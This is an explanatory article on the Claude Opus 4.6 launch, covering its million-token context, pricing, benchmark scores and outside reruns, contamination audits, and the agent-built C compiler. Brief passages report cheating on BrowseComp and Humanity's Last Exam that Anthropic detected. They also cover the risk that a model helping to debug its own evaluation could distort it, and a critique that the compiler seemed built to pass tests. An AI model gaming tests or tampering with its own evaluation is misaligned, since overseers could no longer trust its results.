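# The launch of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026

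## The release and the million-token context window

Claude Opus 4.6 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Opus was then the largest of the three sizes of Claude on general sale, above Sonnet and Haiku. In its launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic put the model on sale that day on claude.ai, on the major cloud platforms, and through its API, which other companies' programs use to send text to the model. API customers pay by the token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes, which is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

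Opus 4.5 had cost the same. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, dated its release to 24 November 2025, which was 73 days before Opus 4.6. The new model raised the number of tokens Claude could take in at once from 200,000 to a million, in beta, and the number it could write from 64,000 to 128,000. Anthropic also added agent teams to its coding tool, Claude Code, so that several copies of Claude could work in parallel.

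The main results table in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical report that accompanied the release, compares Opus 4.6 with two outside models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table was already out of date when it appeared on 5 February. Anthropic claimed the top score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, with 65.4%, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), dated the same day, reported 77.3% for OpenAI's new coding model.

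### Agents, harnesses and effort

The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the instructions, any files, the conversation so far, and the model's own reasoning and answer. Dubach (2026) estimates in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

Few people type enough to fill a context window, but an agent working on a two-line request can fill one in an afternoon. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it uses tools, sees the results and decides its next step. A coding agent might search a project for a function, open the file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again, and each result adds text to the context.

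A harness (or scaffold), such as Claude Code, is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and feedback. The choice of harness affects a model's score. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's older GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 57.5% in a general-purpose harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own.

Opus 4.6 had four effort levels, which set how much it reasoned before answering: low, medium, high (the default) and max. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 65.4% at max and 55.1% at low, where it wrote 40% fewer tokens. More effort did not always help. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using several software tools in sequence, it scored 62.7% at high and 59.5% at max.

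Adaptive thinking and the effort level also affect long jobs. In extended thinking, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Developers could previously only turn this on or off. With adaptive thinking, the model adjusts the depth of its reasoning to the request, and the effort level sets how readily it reasons at length. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.6 could overthink simple tasks, adding expense and delay, and suggested medium effort for those.

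The other feature, context compaction, lets an agent work far past the limit of its context window. When a conversation nears a threshold the developer has chosen, the system replaces the older text with a summary. In tests on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Anthropic triggered compaction at 50,000 tokens and let the model use up to ten million in total. Most questions needed far fewer, but accuracy on the hardest ones kept improving as the limit rose from one million to ten million.

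The main practical argument for a bigger context window is that an agent has to summarise less often, and summaries lose details. One customer complained about compaction during a long debugging session: "Details vanish. You're debugging in circles."

### What a long prompt cost

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model with a million-token context window. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4 already had one, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *Choosing a model*, and *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of the field, dates the beta of that feature to August 2025. Google had offered a million-token window since February 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

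At launch, the million-token window was available only on Anthropic's own developer platform. Prompts over 200,000 tokens were charged at a higher rate of $10 per million input tokens and $37.50 per million output tokens. TechInformed reported that this rate applied to every token in the request, so going one token over the threshold doubled the input cost from $1 to $2.

A prompt of 900,000 tokens therefore cost $9.00 at the premium rate of $10 per million tokens, or $4.50 at the standard rate of $5. A 10,000-token answer added about 38 cents or 25 cents, respectively. Either sum is tolerable for a single question about a large archive, but an agent's costs add up quickly because the harness sends the accumulated context again at every step. Twenty steps at that length cost $180 or $90 in input alone. Caching removes most of this cost. Anthropic's developer documentation for the model, also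 titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, lists a price of 50 cents per million tokens for text that its servers have already stored, so rereading the 900,000 tokens costs 45 cents.

Anthropic dropped the surcharge after five weeks, on 13 March 2026. It also removed the beta label and made the long window the default for Opus 4.6 in the higher Claude Code plans (*1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*). The change surprised Willison (2026), who noted in *13th March 2026* that OpenAI and Google still charged more for long prompts, above 272,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 and 200,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

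### Context rot and how to measure it

A window's size says little about how well a model uses what is in it. Models tend to get worse as the prompt gets longer, a decline that goes by the name of context rot. They overlook a passage they would have found in a shorter text, or mix it up with a similar one. Anthropic's claim for Opus 4.6 was that it suffered much less from this than earlier Claude models, and the main evidence was a test with the unlovely name of MRCR v2, for multi-round coreference resolution. Vodrahalli and colleagues proposed the test in 2024, and OpenAI published the version in common use. It works like this:

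1. The tester assembles a very long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing and an assistant supplies them.
2. Eight of the requests are identical, for instance for a poem on the same subject, and each receives a different poem. These are the eight "needles", and the rest of the conversation is the haystack.
3. At the end the tester asks for one of the eight by its position, such as the fourth, and the model has to reproduce it.
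4. A program compares the model's text with the original and scores the closeness of the match. The average over all problems is the result.

Searching for a keyword does not help because all eight needles match the same words, so the model has to keep count of them. In the million-token version, prompts run from about 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens, and some are too long for the public API. Anthropic ran those with an internal setting and found that leaving them out changed the score by less than one point.

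The system card also covers GraphWalks, which requires more than finding a passage. The tester fills the context with a network of nodes, each named by a meaningless string of characters, with arrows between some of them. In the "parents" task, the model must list every node with an arrow pointing to a given one. In the breadth-first search task, it must list every node exactly a certain number of steps from a given node, so it has to chain many lookups. Scoring uses F1, which falls both when the model misses right answers and when it adds wrong ones. Anthropic reworded an ambiguous instruction and corrected a rule that gave zero for correctly answering "none", so its figures are not exactly comparable with those from the public version.

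| Test (scores in %) | Opus 4.6, 64,000-token thinking budget | Opus 4.6, max effort | Sonnet 4.5, 64,000-token thinking budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 8 needles, 256K | 91.9 | 93.0 | 10.8 |
| MRCR v2, 8 needles, 1M | 78.3 | 76.0 | 18.5 |
| GraphWalks parents, 256K problems only | 95.1 | 95.4 | 81.0 |
| GraphWalks parents, full 1M set | 71.1 | 72.0 | 50.2 |
| GraphWalks breadth-first, 256K problems only | 61.5 | 61.1 | 44.9 |
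| GraphWalks breadth-first, full 1M set | 41.2 | 38.7 | 25.6 |

In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported 76% for Opus 4.6 and 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5, and called the difference "a qualitative shift". (In March it quoted 78.3%, the result with a fixed thinking budget.) Anthropic had no larger model to use for comparison, since Opus 4.5 was limited to 200,000 tokens, but Sonnet 4.5 is smaller and cheaper, so the comparison looks generous to Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 also scored lower on the shorter prompts than on the longer ones, and a model that picked one of the eight needles at random would get at least 12.5%. Sonnet 4.5 was probably close to the minimum score at both lengths, in which case its scores are weak evidence about context rot.

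Sonnet 4.6, released twelve days later, allows a fairer comparison because it can be measured against an earlier Sonnet model. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.8% at a million tokens, so most of the improvement remains. Model size accounts for perhaps ten points of the improvement, and the rest came with the new generation.

Other companies' models scored well below Claude. Anthropic ran the Claude tests itself and took Google's scores from Context Arena, an outside site that runs the same test on many models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% there, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 32.6%. In March, OpenAI reported 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on prompts of 512,000 tokens or more. Scores from different testers are hard to compare. The survey found three published scores for GPT-5.2 at the 256K length, ranging from 63.9% to 77.0% depending on the reasoning setting and the method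 of averaging. That 13-point spread is large, but too small to account for Claude's lead of forty or fifty points.

Opus 4.6 still showed context rot. At max effort, it scored 17 points lower on MRCR with million-token prompts than with 256K prompts. The fall on GraphWalks was steeper than the published figures suggest, because half of the problems in the "1M" set are only 256,000 tokens long. If the published score is a plain average of the two halves, Opus 4.6 scored about 47% for parents and 21% for breadth-first search on the longer half, with the fixed thinking budget. So it could usually find a passage in a million tokens of text, but it was less reliable at following a chain of connections through them.

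### Retrieval and large codebases

Programmers wanted the long window chiefly so that an agent could hold a whole project in context at once. MRCR is partly relevant because, after hours of work, an agent's context contains several versions of the same file, and the agent needs to use the latest. The parents task is closer to programming, since finding which nodes point to a given node has the same form as finding which functions call a given function. But both tests give the model a precise question, while a programmer has to notice, unprompted, when changing one module will break code elsewhere in the project. Neither test has the model edit or run any code.

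An agent can also search a project and open only the files it needs. Dubach doubted that loading everything would always beat a well-built search system, and put the wait before the first word of an answer at over two minutes for a full window. The customers Anthropic quoted in March were more positive. A code-review product could now read large sets of changes whole instead of splitting them up and losing track of links between files. Another firm raised its limit from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that its agent used fewer tokens overall. Because Anthropic selected these testimonials, they show that the window helped some teams but not how many.

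Long-context performance also depends on the harness. Anthropic later described a bug in how Claude Code managed context, which retrieval scores would not have revealed. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and engineers took over a week to trace it.

The best evidence on the link between retrieval and coding came from the next model, released on 16 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* described it as a notable improvement in advanced software engineering. All Things How reported that it scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while its MRCR score at a million tokens fell from 78.3% to 32.2%. Such large changes in opposite directions would be unlikely if coding skill depended heavily on what MRCR measures, although SWE-bench tasks seldom need anything close to a million tokens.

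The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that the score dropped because Opus 4.6 had used a very large thinking budget of a kind that Opus 4.7 did not support. That may be only part of the explanation, since Opus 4.6 did nearly as well with adaptive thinking at max effort. Opus 4.7 improved on GraphWalks, scoring 58.6% on breadth-first search and about 76% on parents. A user Mowshowitz quoted found Opus 4.7 much better than Opus 4.6 at long coding sessions and had worked at 400,000 to 500,000 tokens without trouble.

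Anthropic responded by phasing out MRCR in favour of GraphWalks, arguing that MRCR piles up distractors in a way that real use does not. A second article from All Things How called this argument "partially fair", which seems about right. Telling near-identical passages apart is an odd basis for a whole test, but long agent sessions do require it, and Anthropic had relied on MRCR in both February and March.

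### Successors and retirement

Opus 4.7 kept the price and the million-token window of Opus 4.6, but it splits text differently. The same document can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens, so the window can hold about a quarter less text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated 24 July. Opus 5.5 came next. Anthropic's *Models overview* now recommends it for most work, at $4 and $20 per million tokens, and the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest reasoning and the longest agent runs. Every model in the current line-up has a million-token window, including the small Haiku 5.5.

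Opus 4.6 is still available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as active, with retirement no sooner than 5 February 2027, a year after its release. Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 first, on 22 January.

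## The benchmark scores and the independent reruns

At the start of 2026, AI companies usually summed up a model's coding ability with its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real bug reports. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, slightly below Opus 4.5's 80.9%. But on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, it scored 68.8%, up from 37.6% for Opus 4.5.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

Each task comes from a problem that programmers have already solved in one of 12 open-source Python projects.

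1. The benchmark's authors take the written report of the problem from the code-hosting site GitHub, together with the code change that resolved it.
2. They give the model the report and a copy of the project as it stood before the change.
3. The model searches the project, edits the code and submits a fix. It never sees the tests.
4. A program runs some tests that failed before the original change and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass. The fix counts only if all of them pass.

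Most of the tasks in *SWE-bench Verified* are small. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists 455 of the 500 on its results page as taking less than an hour and only three as taking more than four hours.

Anthropic ran the test 25 times at max effort and reported the average, 80.84%. One task is worth 0.2 points, so the 0.1-point gap to Opus 4.5 equals half a task. When Anthropic added a few sentences to the prompt telling the model to use its tools ideally more than 100 times and to write its own tests first, the score rose to 81.4%, a gain of about three tasks.

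### The reruns disagree

Epoch AI, a research institute, runs 484 of the tasks and omits 16 that do not work reliably on its machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, where a model could look up the human fix.

The benchmark's creators published a new leaderboard in February. They give every model the same prompt and a minimal agent, mini-SWE-agent, which can only type commands. Vals AI also uses mini-SWE-agent. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed the results because they did not come from the labs themselves.

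| Tester | Tasks | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Gap, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 500 | 80.8% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 79% | 77% | about +10 |
| SWE-bench's authors, via Willison | 500 | 75.6% | 76.8% | −6 |
| Vals AI | 500 | 78.2% | 76.4% | +9 |

All the outside scores for Opus 4.6 are two to five points lower than Anthropic's. This is unsurprising because Anthropic used max effort, while Vals AI, for one, used the default settings. Oddly, two testers using the same small agent ranked Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in opposite orders, but the two models were about level on this test. Settings may explain part of the disagreement, because the authors' leaderboard labels Opus 4.5 "high reasoning" and has no such label for Opus 4.6. Chance may explain the rest, since a single run of 500 tasks at these scores has a standard error of nearly two points, though somewhat less when both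 models attempt the same tasks.

Another way to check a score is to use bugs too new for the model to have seen. SWE-rebench collects such tasks, and Opus 4.6 came first on its January 2026 set. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reported that Opus 4.6 came first again in February with 65.3% on 57 tasks, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 64.4% and the Chinese model GLM-5 at 62.8%. Those tasks date from January and February 2026, months after Anthropic's public web data for Opus 4.6 ended in May 2025.

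AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* pointed out that six models that scored within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified were almost six points apart on the fresh tasks, and described this as a hint about how some of them had got their scores. But with 57 tasks, six points is only three or four tasks, and Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by the equivalent of half a task. The fresh tasks are too few to rank the leaders, though they do count in favour of Opus 4.6, since a model that owed its rank to memorised fixes should have ranked lower on them.

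### OpenAI's audit

On 23 February, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other companies to do the same. OpenAI had created the Verified set itself in 2024, by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company dropped it because many of the remaining tasks were faulty and models had seen some of the answers.

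For the first, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One task from the code checker Pylint can be passed only by creating a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description.
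- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the original change fixed three, and the tests check all three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

That makes 82 faulty tasks. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and Opus 4.6 would have been within three points of it. Many people expected scores to level off well short of 100%. One commenter on LessWrong's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had not been sure that even 93.9% was possible.

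Later models exceeded this ceiling. Vals AI lists 17 results above 83.6%, the highest being 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI had called the 82 tasks its engineers faulted "extremely difficult or impossible", but Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82.

It is less clear how the models pass the faulty tasks. They might guess the missing function name, or notice the two neighbouring bugs and fix them too, as a good programmer might, or they may have already seen the original change. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task required but did not describe, along with the version of Django that introduced it. Scores above 83.6% therefore disprove the ceiling, but they don't show that the test is sound. Vals AI has since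 retired the benchmark as saturated, and Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, now labels it "Flawed".

### Had Claude seen the answers?

Contamination, meaning test questions or answers in a model's training data, is hard to avoid here because the projects are public and popular. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 231 of the 500 tasks by Willison's count.

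OpenAI tested whether three other models remembered the tasks by having GPT-5 question them about each one. GPT-5 was given the task, the correct fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. A judge model graded how much the answers revealed, and a second judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models remembered some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the method that one fix had changed in the astronomy library Astropy, reproduced the four lines of code involved, and quoted the programmer's comment above them word for word.

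OpenAI published examples of tasks each model had memorized, but not how many there were. It also tested Opus 4.5, not Opus 4.6. The newer model was very probably exposed to the fixes too, since they were online long before its web data ended, but the audit doesn't show how much that helped it.

Anthropic said in the Opus 4.6 system card that decontamination "is not an exact science", and warned that the model's 99.79% on a 2025 mathematics competition might be inflated. It examined memorisation on SWE-bench more fully in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model that scored 93.9%. Anthropic had a Claude model compare every submitted fix with the original and estimate the probability that the submitted fix was memorised. Signs of memorisation included copied comments, or identical code where other solutions would have worked. If any attempt by any model looked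 suspicious, Anthropic dropped that task for all the models and recalculated their scores. It repeated this at many levels of strictness.

Anthropic did this analysis to defend Mythos Preview, whose lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points at Anthropic's reference setting. But the analysis is also evidence about Opus 4.6. Its pass rate fell as Anthropic put the suspect tasks back in, so Opus 4.6 did worse on those tasks than on the clean ones, the opposite of what one would expect if memorised answers were raising its score. The check was limited because the auditor was also a Claude model and could only detect memorisation that left traces in the code. It could miss a model that remembered which file to change and wrote the rest afresh.

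OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where its probe had found much less contamination. Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2% and GPT-5.4 at 57.7%, according to the Mythos Preview system card. Mythos Preview scored 77.8%.

### ARC-AGI-2

The gain on ARC-AGI-2 was far too large to be noise. Each puzzle in this test typically has two or three example pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border, and harder puzzles combine several such steps. The model has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles don't require language or specialist knowledge. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the older ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's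 *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The foundation that created the test also measured the score, using puzzles it keeps private. Opus 4.6 scored 69.17% at high effort with a budget of 120,000 thinking tokens. Anthropic's results table lists 68.8%, probably because it reports runs at max effort. The difference is trivial, and Anthropic noted that the model tended to use up its thinking budget at every effort level. The table also lists 45.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which it labels GPT-5.2.

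Scores on this test depend heavily on how much the tester spends. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle, and a system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30. An Opus 4.6 attempt that used the whole thinking budget cost $3 at Anthropic's prices. Opus 4.6 led only among models in their ordinary configurations. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reported a score of 72.9% for a setup that made GPT-5.2 revise its answers repeatedly, at about 11 times the cost per puzzle.

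Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but not specifically for ARC-AGI-2. Both tests use the same format, so training on the first could still help with the second. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that keeping puzzles private no longer protects a test of this kind. A company can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning. Few of the private puzzles will then differ much from those the model has practised on. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the leading models, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. There is no comparable evidence about Opus 4.6, so how much of its gain came from practice is unknown.

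The record lasted less than six months. Opus 5 scored 90.4% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of a harness

The foundation's next test, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions. It has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best result of any model when the test was released, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

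The scoring makes failure look more complete than it was. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needs by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1% for that level. Later levels also carry more weight, so the first level of a five-level game counts for only a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using three to four times as many actions as a good human player, would score about 0.5%.

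Researchers working with the foundation also tested models with a better harness, which they had designed with three of the public games in mind. On a variant of another game, TR87, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that the model could read the grids, and that a harness that helps with some games may be useless for others. It therefore left special harnesses out of its official scores.

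That policy is reasonable for a harness full of hints about the games, but it also excluded some quite general features. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long conversations. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* now lists that newer model at 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning. The 0.50% for Opus 4.6 therefore partly reflects the bare setup it ran in, although the BP35 results suggest that a better setup would not have helped it in every game.

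### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks 15 times. It led GPT-5.2-Codex by 7.9 points when both models used the same harness, but by only 0.7 points, the equivalent of less than one task, when GPT-5.2-Codex used OpenAI's own harness.

The same problem affects the 77.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day. Anthropic later reran the next OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's harness and got 68.3%, while OpenAI had reported 75.1%. If GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell by as much in a rerun, it would be about 70%, still higher than Opus 4.6's.

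Time limits also affect scores, because a model on slow servers completes fewer steps before time runs out. When Anthropic allowed four hours per task and used corrected versions of the tasks, Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%. The maintainers have since moved to version 2.1. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's harness and 78.2% in the general-purpose one, so a lead of a point or two means little unless both models used the same harness.

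### Corrections, and the model's part in its own testing

Anthropic lowered several scores in the weeks after the launch, because a better cheating detector had found cases that the first one missed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, three more cases lowered the score with web search and other tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, the web-search test, three more lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers in a BrowseComp run that used several agents. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These changes are too small to alter any comparison.

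Anthropic also acknowledged in the system card that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing the model, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with dangerous goals could use such access to distort its own evaluation. Anthropic thought this unlikely for Opus 4.6, having found no sign of such goals, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand, which could also let in ordinary bugs.

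This is a good reason to value the outside runs. Epoch AI, Vals AI and the ARC Prize Foundation used their own code, and none got a score far from Anthropic's. Most of the other scores in the system card had no such check. The practice continued with the next model, Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic had Opus 4.6 grade the answers to Humanity's Last Exam and search the transcripts for cheating.

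## Agent teams and the C compiler experiment

Agent teams in Claude Code put several copies of Claude to work on the same project, whereas SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench test one agent on one task at a time. On launch day, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Carlini also called this approach "agent teams", but he used his own harness, which works quite differently from the Claude Code feature.

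### Agent teams in Claude Code

Anthropic released agent teams as a research preview, and the feature is still experimental and off by default. Anthropic currently documents it in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. After switching it on, the user asks for a team in ordinary language, for example three teammates to review a code change, one for security, one for speed and one for test coverage.

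The session the user is typing in becomes the lead. It starts the teammates, each a separate Claude Code session, and puts tasks on a shared list. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate can take the next free one after finishing its current one. A file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task, and teammates can't claim a task that depends on unfinished work.

Each teammate has its own context window and loads the project's standing instructions and tools. It receives a starting prompt from the lead but doesn't see the lead's conversation with the user. Teammates can message each other by name. Claude Code also has subagents, which are cheaper and mostly just return a result to the agent that started them.

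The user can open any teammate's session and redirect, interrupt or stop it without going through the lead. Teammates' permission requests appear in the lead's session for the user to approve, and a teammate can't approve one on the user's behalf.

At launch, Anthropic recommended agent teams for "independent, read-heavy work like codebase reviews". Agents that only read can't overwrite each other's changes. In its documentation, Anthropic also suggests using teams for debugging, with each teammate testing a different explanation, and for building new features, with each teammate owning separate files. For sequential work or edits to the same file, it recommends a single session or subagents. It suggests starting with three to five teammates and warns that a team left unattended for too long may waste effort.

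Carlini's project went against most of this advice. He had sixteen agents write closely connected code for two weeks, largely unattended.

### Carlini's harness

Carlini's harness had no lead and no messages between agents. It relied on git, the standard tool for tracking and merging changes to code, and worked like this:

1. Each agent runs in its own container, an isolated software environment, with its own copy of the project. A shared copy sits outside the containers.
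2. The agent picks a task and claims it by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder of current tasks. If two agents claim the same task, git forces the second to choose another.
3. The agent does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result to the shared copy and deletes its text file.
4. An endless loop starts a new session in a fresh container, with the same prompt, and the cycle repeats.

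Each agent chose its own work, usually what Carlini called the "next most obvious" problem. Since every session began with an empty context window, he told the agents to keep notes on the state of the project for later sessions. He also assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, another to criticise the design, and a third to write documentation.

Claude Code's agent teams could not have run in Carlini's loop, which started each session in non-interactive mode. According to the current documentation, Claude doesn't create teammates in that mode.

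Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and their feedback. The tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a file to save space in the context window. He added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running them. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he built a system that checked every change against the existing tests.

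### Why the agents got stuck on Linux

At first the work was easy to divide because hundreds of separate tests were failing and each agent could take a different one. When the pass rate reached 99%, each agent moved on to a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents got no further than one. Carlini split the problem up again with GCC, an established C compiler that already compiled the kernel correctly:

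1. The harness chose random kernel files for Claude's compiler and compiled the rest, most of the kernel, with GCC.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled.
3. If the kernel failed, the harness switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again, to narrow down where the bug was.

Agents given different random files found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs required another search.

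This was a clever solution, but it depended on having a finished compiler, GCC, to compare against. A team building something new would have no such reference.

### Results and stated limits

The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, consuming 2 billion input tokens and generating 140 million output tokens. The work cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents for each of the compiler's 100,000 lines of Rust. A single agent running the same sessions one after another would have needed about 32 weeks.

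The compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the video tool FFmpeg, the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and passed about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

Carlini was open about its limits:

- **Boot code.** An x86 machine starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows 32 kilobytes for that code. Claude's version took over 60, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. It doesn't need GCC's help on ARM or RISC-V.
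- **Assembler and linker.** These tools turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Claude's versions were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration video.
- **Speed.** With every optimisation on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with every optimisation off.
- **Fragility.** New features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, without full success, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

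Carlini had set earlier Claude models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, so the compiler results suggest a difference on long projects that the benchmark didn't measure. These results are weaker evidence than a benchmark, though, because Carlini gave no figures for the earlier attempts and didn't say whether they had the same harness or budget.

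### What other people found

Anthropic published the compiler's code and its full history, so outsiders could check it. Within hours, a user reported that the "hello world" example in the instructions didn't compile on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu. The compiler was looking in the wrong place for two standard files.

The blog post *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes an attempt to build the kernel. The compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the build failed at the linking stage with 40,784 errors. The post traces them to faulty entries in the compiled files. The assembler normally writes these entries, so the failure probably reflects the buggy assembler that Carlini had mentioned, and doesn't show that his kernel failed to boot.

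The same post contains the most quoted speed test. SQLite gave correct answers when built with Claude's compiler, but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a set of queries that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimised GCC. That is 737 times as long, but a single query took up almost all the time. The other 41 operations took roughly ten times as long as with GCC. The post attributes the slow query to a billion steps that were each a few times slower. But the GCC build answered it in 0.047 seconds, too fast for a billion steps, so it must have used a shortcut that the other build missed. This suggests that Claude's compiler introduced a bug as well as producing slow code.

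Other tests gave less extreme results. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran compiled a small simulator program, which ran 2.76 times slower than with optimised GCC but 12% faster than with unoptimised GCC. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is a spoof with real measurements. On eight programs from a standard processor benchmark, performance was on average over 70% lower than with GCC, and one program kept crashing on an Arm chip. The compiler also accepted invalid code that GCC rejected.

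Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He called the project a milestone because the agents had kept a consistent design across a large system. He compared the compiler to a "competent textbook implementation" by a strong undergraduate team and saw nothing novel in it. His main criticism was that some design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, so the compiler would not work well on other code.

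The compiler researcher Regehr (2026) ran a harder test using Csmith and YARPGen, his group's tools for generating random C programs to catch compilers producing wrong results. A user had already found that Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no more errors.

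So Lattner was right that the published compiler was unreliable outside its tests, but its design was sound enough to repair. Regehr had thought the design might be too flawed for that. He still called the 11 bugs basic mistakes that a serious compiler would not contain. The tools also cover only part of the C language.

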